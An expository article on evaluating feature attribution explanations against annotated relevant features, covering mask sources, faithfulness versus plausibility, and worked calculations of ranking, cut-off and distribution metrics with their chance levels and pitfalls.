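# Evaluating explanation methods against annotated relevant features: metrics and the reliability of the annotations

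## What is compared when an explanation is checked against marked features

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a table column, a graph edge) a number for how much it mattered to that output. Researchers use these numbers to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures, such as a cancer detector that relies on a clinic's timestamp in the corner of an X-ray. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One way to choose between methods is to mark the relevant parts of the input in advance and then measure how well each method's numbers pick out the marked parts.

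### Relevance scores and reference masks

Suppose a classifier flags the post "Nobody asked you, you pathetic little clown, so go away" as abusive. An explanation method scores each of its ten words. A person who has not seen the scores highlights the three words that they think make the post abusive.

| | Nobody | asked | you | you | pathetic | little | clown | so | go | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
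| Score | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Highlighted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the upper row is a relevance score, which an explanation method assigns to one feature for one prediction. The lower row is a reference mask, which shows the features that someone has marked as relevant. An input with *d* features has *d* real-valued scores and a mask of *d* zeros and ones. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) lists "attribution map", "saliency map" and "importance map" as names for the same set of scores. Many papers call the mask the "ground truth", but that term leaves unclear what the mask is the truth about.

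In the example, two of the three highest scores fall on highlighted words, but "little", which is also highlighted, gets a low score. The table can't show whether the classifier used "little" and the explanation method failed to detect it, or the classifier ignored the word. If the classifier ignored it, the low score is correct and the mask describes something other than the classifier.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words or word pieces per post, and the average post has 23. The paper compares these highlights with the words that mattered most to several models according to LIME. This explanation method fits a simple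 model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. On one hateful post, the models that chose the right label differed in the words they relied on. BERT, a widely used language model, chose the wrong label for that post even though the annotators had highlighted several of the words that mattered most to it.

A handful of other explanation methods recur in the literature on reference masks:

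- The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved.
- Occlusion removes or overwrites a feature and takes the resulting drop in the output as its score.
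- Shapley values, which the SHAP family of methods estimates, come from game theory: a feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins the features already present, over every order in which the features could arrive.
- Class activation maps combine the activations inside an image network into a map of the regions that raised a class's score; the Grad-CAM variant also uses gradients.
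- GNNExplainer, made for graph neural networks (networks that take nodes and edges as input), learns a weight for each edge such that the heavily weighted part of the graph suffices to reproduce the prediction.

Even when an explanation method's scores are calculated correctly, they depend on choices within the method. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and explain its output at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns each feature 0.5 if the neutral input is (0, 0). If the neutral input is (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the neutral input. Both results are correct, so a mismatch between scores and mask can reflect a difference in what the method measures as well as a failure to measure it.

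### Where the marks come from

Experimenters can plant the relevant features in the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) do this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, starting from the timestamp problem. They first replace each cancer image's label with the result of a coin toss, so that nothing in the original image predicts the label, and then add a watermark to the images labelled positive. Without the random labels, a model could keep using the tumours and ignore the watermark. With them, a model can beat chance only by using the watermark, apart from luck on a small test set, so the watermarked region serves as the reference mask.

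A mask can also come from how the model is built. If researchers write the classifier as a set of rules, or set a network's weights by hand, they know which features enter the calculation before running any explanation method. *AttributionLab* (2023) builds both the data and the network this way, on the grounds that even 100 percent accuracy does not show that a trained network has learned the rule behind the labels. However, a hand-built network may not behave like the trained networks that people want explained.

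People can also mark the relevant features, as in HateXplain. Human marks are the only kind available in any quantity for ordinary text and photographs, but they are noisy. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on the HateXplain highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Three questions about the same features

A researcher who checks scores against a mask may want to know which features are associated with the label in the data, which features the model used, or which features people find relevant. Researchers often use the same mask to answer all three questions, but the answers can differ widely, as a well-known case from image recognition shows.

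PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to train and test image classifiers. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the associated competition nor its participants noticed the pattern for many years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were accurate on this collection. They scored each pixel's relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The Fisher vector model's scores concentrated on a source tag in the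 lower left corner, found in about a fifth of the horse pictures, while the network's scores fell on the horse and its rider.

They then altered the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output and left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari turned the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". For a tagged horse picture, then, the correct mask depends on the question:

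| | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the label in the data | horse and tag | horse and tag |
| Used by the model | mainly the tag | horse and rider |
| Relevant in a person's eyes | horse | horse |

An explanation method that highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector model would score badly against a human mask, precisely because it was right.

This evidence depends on the cutting and pasting, since the heatmap alone would not be enough. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The network trained on the 80/20 version used the watermark. It ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture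 92 percent of the time on similar data, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Yet all five explanation methods in the study gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, regardless of which version the network was trained on. Between the 80/20 and half-and-half networks, the difference in training accounted for at most 3 percent of the variation in that importance. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

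Some of that importance may be deserved. A network can use an uninformative watermark by subtracting it from the picture, and the network that had never seen watermarks did somewhat worse when they appeared. But for most of the methods, that network's scores on the watermark were clearly higher than those for the network that had learned to exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scores track reliance. A bright patch on a map is therefore not enough to infer that a network depends on what is there. The horse result still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the dependence directly.

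In tabular data too, the features that carry information can differ from the features that a model uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, and computed Shapley values in two ways. If the calculation breaks the correlations between features when it fills in the missing ones, body mass index gets a score of zero, as it should, because the model never receives it. If the calculation preserves the correlations, body mass index gets a nonzero score, because it carries information about the features that the model receives.

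Chen and colleagues defend both. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, and in their experiment on loan data, the correlation-breaking scores were much better at identifying changes that lowered the predicted risk of default. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one fitted model. In a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the correlation-preserving scores recovered more of the 40. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, call the two aims model-centric and data-centric. They note that a model often needs only some of the informative features and may also use uninformative ones. Relating redundant features to masks requires a separate theory.

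### Faithfulness and plausibility

Interpreting a good match with a mask requires distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider relevant. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers habitually confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In its example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd.

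They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor human-provided labels. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human labels show what the model *should* do, but an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that agreement with human highlights supports only plausibility, because a text classifier may succeed by picking up grammatical quirks that no annotator would mark.

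A human mask can, however, be a fair test of an explanation if it marks the features the model used, and a person may well have marked those. With the horse pictures, a human mask is a fair test of an explanation of the neural network but a misleading test of an explanation of the Fisher vector model. Separate evidence, such as the result of cutting out the tag, is needed to tell which case applies. Planted features may also differ from the features the model uses unless the experimenter ensures that they match, as Zhou and colleagues do with their coin tosses. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) therefore separate truth about the process that generated the data from truth about the model's behaviour, and count only the latter as the target of an explanation, even where the model relies on a spurious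 correlation.

### Deletion tests, and why researchers want marks

Marking relevant features takes considerable work, and most evaluations of faithfulness do without it. The usual alternative is the deletion test, which replaces features with a neutral value one at a time, in descending order of relevance score, and records the model's output at each step. If the scores are right, the output for the predicted class should fall quickly, so a low average over the steps counts as success. The test needs only the model and the input, and it examines the model's own behaviour, which is what faithfulness concerns.

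Its weakness is that the altered input may not resemble the data the classifier learned from. Deleting "clown" from the example post leaves "Nobody asked you, you pathetic little, so go away", which is unlike the sentences in the training data. If the classifier's output drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they overwrote a random 90 percent of the input in pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network of the same design, trained on pictures with the same damage, reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there but the original network could not use it.

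The problem can be even worse in text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that classifies the sentiment of single words, and a test that compares the model's output for a word with its output for a special mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and settings. Hase and colleagues therefore add heavily masked copies of the inputs to the training data, which lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. This remedy works for models that can be retrained.

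The choice of neutral value also affects which method scores best. In a linear model, the output is a sum of weights times feature values. Overwriting feature *i* with zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the best ranking orders features by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the best ranking depends on the weights alone. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal under the zero replacement, and that the plain gradient is optimal under the noise. When they tested over 15 explanation methods on a real image network, the ranking of the methods changed heavily with the replacement. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images close to natural ones.

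Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each round of deletion, a procedure known as remove-and-retrain. This deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but Gevaert and colleagues point out that the retrained model can use other evidence in what is left, so the result measures how informative the deleted pixels were in the data rather than how much the original model relied on them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the procedure persistently favours blurry maps. There is no settled way to avoid these difficulties. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

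Scoring an explanation against a reference mask requires no altered input. The classifier receives the post as written, the explanation method produces its ten numbers, and those numbers are compared with the marks. Occlusion and SHAP still feed the model altered inputs to compute their scores, but any resulting distortion now correctly counts as an error of the explanation method and no longer distorts the standard used to judge it.

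## How the scores are calculated

Suppose an explanation method has scored ten features, and an experimenter has marked features 1, 3 and 6 as relevant.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Marked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The features are listed from highest score to lowest, so a feature's number is also its rank, and the scores add up to 1. Below, *d* is the number of features (10), *M* is the set of marked features and *m* is its size (3). Some metrics use only the order of the scores, some compare the set of features scoring above a cut-off with *M*, and some use the size of each score.

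### Metrics that use the order

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counted as half. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold falls, this curve plots the share of marked features above it (the true positive rate) against the share of unmarked features above it (the false positive rate). *KIGNet* (2025), a paper on classifying jets of particles, gives both definitions for classifiers, where the metric is most common. As a formula:

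AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × (d − m))

Three marked and seven unmarked features make 21 pairs. Feature 1 outscores all seven unmarked features, feature 3 outscores six and feature 6 outscores four, which gives 17/21, or 0.81.

Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking. Precision at rank *r*, written P(r), is the share of the top *r* features that are marked. Average precision is the mean of this share over the ranks r₁, …, rₘ at which the marked features appear:

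AP = (P(r₁) + … + P(rₘ)) / m

In the example, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. It estimates AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, where recall is the share of marked features found so far. Some software joins the points of that curve with straight lines, which gives 0.68 for the same ranking, so "AUPRC" may refer to different calculations in different papers.

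Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* features that are marked. If two of the top three are marked, precision at 3 is 2/3. "Top-k hit rate" can mean this share, or it can mean whether the top *k* features include at least one marked feature. The second criterion is much easier to meet.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) sets *k* to the number of features in the mask and calls the result relevance rank accuracy. Its test pairs computer-rendered scenes of geometric shapes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For that question, the mask is the sphere's pixels. Our example has three marked features, so its relevance rank accuracy equals its precision at 3, which is 0.67. The pointing game sets *k* to 1 and checks whether the highest-scored feature is marked. The example counts as a hit because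 its highest-scored feature, feature 1, is marked. Arras and colleagues warn that on ordinary photographs, a rule that always picks the centre of the picture already does well.

These metrics depend on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. A method that gave feature 1 a score of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among the other nine features, in the same order, would get the same result on every metric.

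### Metrics that apply a cut-off

IoU compares the set of selected features, *T*, with the set of marked features:

IoU = |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

If *T* holds the top three features, it shares features 1 and 3 with the mask, and the two sets together contain features 1, 2, 3 and 6. IoU is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. Token F1, the usual choice for text, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2|T ∩ M| / (|T| + |M|)

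The score here is 4/6, or 0.67. For any single item, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics always rank explanations of that item identically. When the selection is the same size as the mask, F1 equals relevance rank accuracy. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) derives the corresponding link between IoU and rank accuracy.

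F1 and IoU can no longer agree on which method is better once a researcher averages them over items. Say one method gets F1 scores of 1 and 0 on two posts, and another gets 0.6 on both. The second method has a higher average F1 (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower average IoU (0.43 against 0.5).

Both metrics depend on where the cut-off falls:

| Features selected | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
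|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Setting *k* to the size of the mask removes an arbitrary choice, but that size is unknown when explaining a new prediction. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets a classifier's cutoff in a similar way, flagging the top 0.17 percent of transactions in credit card data where 0.17 percent are fraudulent. Choosing a fixed *k* doesn't require the mask, but if *k* is 5 and an item has two marked features, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only 0.4.

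IOU-F1 calculates F1 from unbroken stretches of text instead of single words. A selected stretch counts as a match if its IoU with some marked stretch reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose the ten features are the words of a sentence in order. The top three form one stretch, words 1 to 3, while the marks form three stretches of one word each. The selected stretch has an IoU of only 1/3 with word 1 and with word 3, so nothing matches and IOU-F1 is 0, although token F1 is 0.67. A simpler variant compares the whole selection with the whole mask. The IoU is then 0.5, so the explanation passes only if the rule is "at least 0.5" rather than "more than 0.5".

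Metrics with a cut-off ignore differences in score among the selected features and among the rest. Arras and colleagues also object that IoU favours explanations that cover an object's whole surface, while a classifier may need only part of the object. Rank accuracy with *k* equal to the mask size has much the same bias, since it too reaches 1 only when the top-scoring features fill the mask.

### Metrics that use the amounts

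Relevance mass accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the share of the total score that falls on marked features:

Mass = (sum of the scores in M) / (sum of all scores)

The example gives 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.52. This metric does not penalize a model for using only part of an object, because the scores need not cover the whole mask. For the same reason, it does not show when a method has missed a marked feature. The result would still be 0.52 if feature 1 had the entire 0.52 and features 3 and 6 had zero.

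Several other metrics treat the scores and the mask as two distributions. After scaling, the scores eᵢ add up to 1 and so do the mask values gᵢ, which here are 1/3 for each marked feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a metric called similarity, the sum of the smaller value at each feature:

Similarity = Σ min(eᵢ, gᵢ)

The similarity is also 0.52, because no marked feature has more than its one-third share. If feature 1 had the whole 0.52, the similarity would fall to 0.33.

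Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which lower is better, penalises marked features with very low scores much more severely:

KL = Σ gᵢ ln(gᵢ / eᵢ)

The divergence in the example is 0.82. Unmarked features have gᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum, so the way the remaining score is split among them doesn't affect the result. If any marked feature has a score of zero, the divergence is infinite. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the scores, but the size of that constant can determine the result. If feature 6's score of 0.07 were moved to feature 2, leaving feature 6 at zero, the divergence would be 7.6 with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.8 with a constant of 10⁻⁵.

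Unlike the metrics above, earth mover's distance takes account of how far a misplaced score is from the mask. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. For features in a row, it equals the sum, over positions, of the absolute difference between the running totals of the two distributions. If the ten features in the example are neighbouring words, the result is 0.66, meaning that a unit of score has to move about two-thirds of a word on average. The metric suits pixels and words, but table columns have no natural distance between them, so an evaluator would have to define one.

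### What a random explanation would score

These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level. If the ten scores are shuffled, expected AUROC is 0.5 regardless of how many features are marked. Expected precision at *k*, rank accuracy, relevance mass and pointing-game success all equal the share of marked features, which is 0.3 here. The looser version of the hit rate, which needs only one marked feature in the top three, has an expected value of 0.71.

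Average precision is more complicated. Its chance level is often given as the share of marked features, and *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) adopts that value by convention for scores that are all equal. A random order does better than this on short inputs. A marked feature is equally likely to be at any rank *r*, and the precision there counts the feature itself plus, on average, (r − 1)(m − 1)/(d − 1) other marked features above it. Averaging over all ranks gives

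expected AP = (H + (m − 1)(d − H)/(d − 1)) / d, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d.

If three of ten features are marked, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.45, higher than the 0.30 share of marked features. With one marked word in ten, it is 0.29, nearly three times the share. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels but large for a short social media post.

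KL divergence and earth mover's distance have no fixed chance level, so the table compares their values with those for a flat map, which gives every feature the same score. The right-hand columns show the results when 90 more irrelevant features, all with a score of zero, follow the original ten.

| Metric | 10 features | Chance | 100 features | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
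| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Precision at 3, rank accuracy, token F1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| IoU of the top three | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Relevance mass, similarity | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Pointing game | hit | 0.30 | hit | 0.03 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.82 | 1.20 (flat) | 0.82 | 3.51 (flat) |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.66 | 2.17 (flat) | 0.66 | 47.2 (flat) |

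The chance level of IOU-F1 depends on how the marked words are arranged, so the practical way to find it is to shuffle the scores many times.

Averaging over items with masks of different sizes can hide the chance level. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi explain a network that classifies 15 kinds of disturbance in voltage signals, and they mark as relevant the moments when a signal differs from its clean version. Their standard explanation has an average relevance mass of 0.64. But in eight classes the disturbance lasts for nearly the whole signal, so almost any map scores close to 1. The average for the other seven classes is 0.23.

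### AUROC against average precision when relevant features are rare

In the table, adding 90 easy features raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.99, because 287 of the 291 pairs are then in the right order. Average precision stays at 0.72. This is common in practice. For example, a photograph may have thousands of background pixels that no reasonable method would rank highly.

Many researchers conclude that AUROC is unsuitable when the positive class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says it can be deceptive then, because the false positive rate divides by the number of negatives and can stay low despite many false positives. *VAE-Inf* also prefers the precision-recall curve. For example, if the only three relevant features among 100 are ranked 11, 12 and 13, AUROC is 0.90 even though none of the top ten features is relevant, while average precision is 0.16.

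Other researchers think this criticism of AUROC is a misunderstanding. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading and says that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) use simulations and a biological case study to argue that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance while the precision-recall curve is highly sensitive to it.

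This is consistent with the table, because the effect on AUROC depends on which irrelevant features are added. Suppose each of the seven unmarked features in the example is replaced by ten copies with the same score. Relevant features become rarer but no easier to tell apart from irrelevant ones, so AUROC stays at 0.81, while average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.42. Rarity alone doesn't change AUROC, but AUROC rises when the added features are easy to tell apart from the relevant ones, as background pixels usually are.

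McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out exactly how the metrics differ. Take each relevant feature's score as a threshold *t*, let FPR(t) be the share of irrelevant features above it, and average over the relevant features:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of irrelevant features) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all features above t]

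In the ten-feature example, the false positive rates at features 1, 3 and 6 are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. AUROC is one minus their average, or 0.81. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of features scored at least as high, which is 0.3 at feature 3 and 0.6 at feature 6, so an error near the top counts for more.

Correcting a single error shows the effect most clearly. Swapping the features ranked 2 and 3 puts the relevant features at ranks 1, 2 and 6, while swapping those ranked 5 and 6 puts them at 1, 3 and 5. Either swap raises AUROC to 18/21, but average precision rises to 0.83 with the first swap and only to 0.76 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any misordered adjacent pair adds the same amount to AUROC but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair is ranked.

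"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" concludes that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. It recommends AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for cases where misses are harmful, and AUPRC for tasks such as information retrieval, where people act only on the top results. A search of more than 1.5 million papers, reported in the same paper, found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

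For explanations, this advice favours average precision more often than McDermott and colleagues' default would suggest, since people usually look only at the few most highlighted words or regions. AUROC fits better when no relevant feature should end up far down the list, as when an auditor is looking for every feature that influenced a decision. Its high values on images make it a poor absolute grade, since an explanation can score 0.90 even if its ten top-ranked features are all irrelevant, but it can still fairly compare two methods on the same masks.

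### Choices that change the result

Many explanation methods give negative scores to features that lowered the output, and researchers have to decide how to treat these scores. Suppose feature 2 has a score of −0.20 instead of 0.20. Taking absolute values leaves the metrics unchanged. With signed scores, feature 2 drops to the bottom of the ranking, which raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 and average precision from 0.72 to 0.87. Relevance mass is 0.52 with absolute values, 0.65 if negative scores are set to zero and 0.87 if they keep their sign and reduce the total. Signed relevance mass can take any value when the total is close to zero. The right choice depends on what the mask covers. Absolute values are appropriate if it covers everything that influenced the output. If annotators highlighted only the evidence for a label, absolute values would penalise a method for correctly scoring the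 evidence against it.

Colour images need a further step, because each pixel has three scores, one per colour channel, that must be combined into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them, including sums, absolute values and maxima, and reported the best one for each method and metric. They also chose each method's settings on the test questions. They tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, with five noise levels and four sample sizes on top of the ten combinations. Grad-CAM already produces one non-negative number per pixel, so it needed no combining. Taking the best of many tries favours methods with more options, and the best map for one metric may not be the best for another. Arras and colleagues disclose this tuning, which makes their figures closer to upper limits than to what a user should expect.

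Rescaling does not affect ranking metrics, but it can change metrics that depend on the size of the scores. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi take absolute values and then rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescaling the ten-feature example this way raises relevance mass from 0.52 to 0.54, because subtracting the minimum removes a larger share of low scores than of high ones.

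Ties matter most for methods that give many features a score of zero. Suppose only feature 1 has a nonzero score. AUROC counts ties as half and is 0.67. Average precision depends on how the software orders the nine tied features. If it keeps them in the order of the data file, the result is 0.72, the same as for the full set of scores, even though the method no longer distinguishes features 3 and 6 from the rest. The best order gives 1.00 and the worst gives 0.51. Using one point on the curve for all nine gives 0.53. If the software keeps the file order, a benchmark that always lists the planted features first would always produce the best result. Precision at *k* and IoU also depend on the order of tied features when the cut-off falls inside a group of ties.

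Researchers can calculate a metric for each item and average the results, or pool the features of all items into one list and calculate the metric once. In an example with two posts of three words each, the marked word in the first post has a score of 0.30 and the others have 0.20 and 0.10. In the second post, the marked word has 0.06 and the others have 0.03 and 0.01. The marked word has the highest score in both posts, so the AUROC for each post is 1. In the pooled list, the second post's marked word ranks below two unmarked words from the first, and AUROC drops to 0.75. Pooling makes sense if a score means the same thing in every item, as a drop in predicted probability does. If the scale is arbitrary, pooling mixes differences between posts with differences between words in the same post.

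Pooling has a further drawback with AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5 and 1 percent and repeatedly chose whichever random change to the ranking most improved overall AUPRC. AUROC rose in the group with more positives and fell in the other. When they selected by overall AUROC instead, both groups improved together. Pooled explanations could behave similarly if some posts have many marked words and others few. However, the supporting theorem assumes that scores in the low-rate group are accurate probabilities, which relevance scores seldom are.

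Some items have no marked features, such as the normal posts in HateXplain. For these items, AUROC and average precision are undefined, relevance mass is always zero, and IoU is zero if the method selects anything. Most researchers leave such items out, as Chen, Yu and Muttaqi do with undisturbed signals. That is reasonable for measuring how well a method finds relevant features, but the evaluation then doesn't test whether the method highlights features in items that have none marked. Counting these items as zero can lower the average substantially. If half the posts have no marked features and the average IoU on the others is 0.5, the overall average falls to 0.25.

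Arras and colleagues discard cases in which Grad-CAM produces a map of all zeros, and Chen, Yu and Muttaqi omit such maps from their averages. Leaving them out makes a method look better than it is, because a blank map is a failure to explain. In Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's main comparison, the highest relevance mass, 0.683, is an average over 2,901 of 3,000 signals, because the other 99 maps were blank. They run their significance tests on matched signals, however. Finally, when an item has several equally valid masks, a researcher may take the best match over all of them.

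### How far the metrics agree

Metrics that use the same mask can rank explanation methods in nearly opposite orders. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on silhouettes of artificial birds and measured the true importance of each body part by removing it. Their version of AUROC draws the irrelevant pixels at random from the image.

| Method | Similarity | AUROC | KL divergence (lower is better) |
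|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME is the worst method by similarity and the best by the other two metrics. Similarity ranks one method above the other in 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, and AUROC reverses the order in 12 of those. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, this happens because LIME and KernelSHAP score whole segments of the image in this experiment, and the segmentation separates the bird from the background. This separation gives them a high AUROC, but they still divide the importance wrongly among the bird's parts, which lowers similarity. The differences in similarity are small compared with the variation between images, so the similarity ranking is weak evidence.

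The conflict appears in only some of their experiments. On time series, all three metrics ranked RISE first and LIME second. On tabular data, they used only similarity and KL divergence, which ranked all six methods identically. The choice of metric therefore matters more for some kinds of data than for others.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi found a similar conflict between relevance mass and IoU. They produced 100 plausible versions of their network, explained each one, and for each moment kept a score that only about 5 percent of the versions fell below. Compared with the standard explanation, this cautious map raised average relevance mass from 0.64 to 0.66 but lowered IoU from 0.68 to 0.64. For swells, which are temporary rises in voltage, relevance mass rose from 0.44 to 0.63 and IoU fell from 0.75 to 0.60. The cautious map concentrated its score on a part of the disturbance that nearly all versions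 of the network relied on, and ranked the rest less well. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wants to find only the most reliable part of the disturbance or all of it.

The choice of metric can determine whether an explanation method beats a trivial baseline. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, compared seven methods with maps of where people looked in 50 photographs. As a baseline, they used a fixed spot at the centre of every image, which depends on neither the picture nor the model. The spot beat five of the seven methods on correlation with the gaze maps, where it scored 0.35, but lost to all seven on similarity, where it scored 0.33. The method that matched gaze best came only fifth in the deletion test, which measures faithfulness. Fifty images are too few to settle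 the exact order, but the baseline's change in rank between the two metrics is large.

The largest comparisons of metrics do not use reference masks. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and simplicity. They then tested whether metrics with the same aim agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27 percent of cases for four others, including occlusion and DeepLIFT. Changing the dataset or the network had little effect on the level of disagreement. A researcher who used only one or two metrics could therefore have placed those four methods almost anywhere in the ranking.

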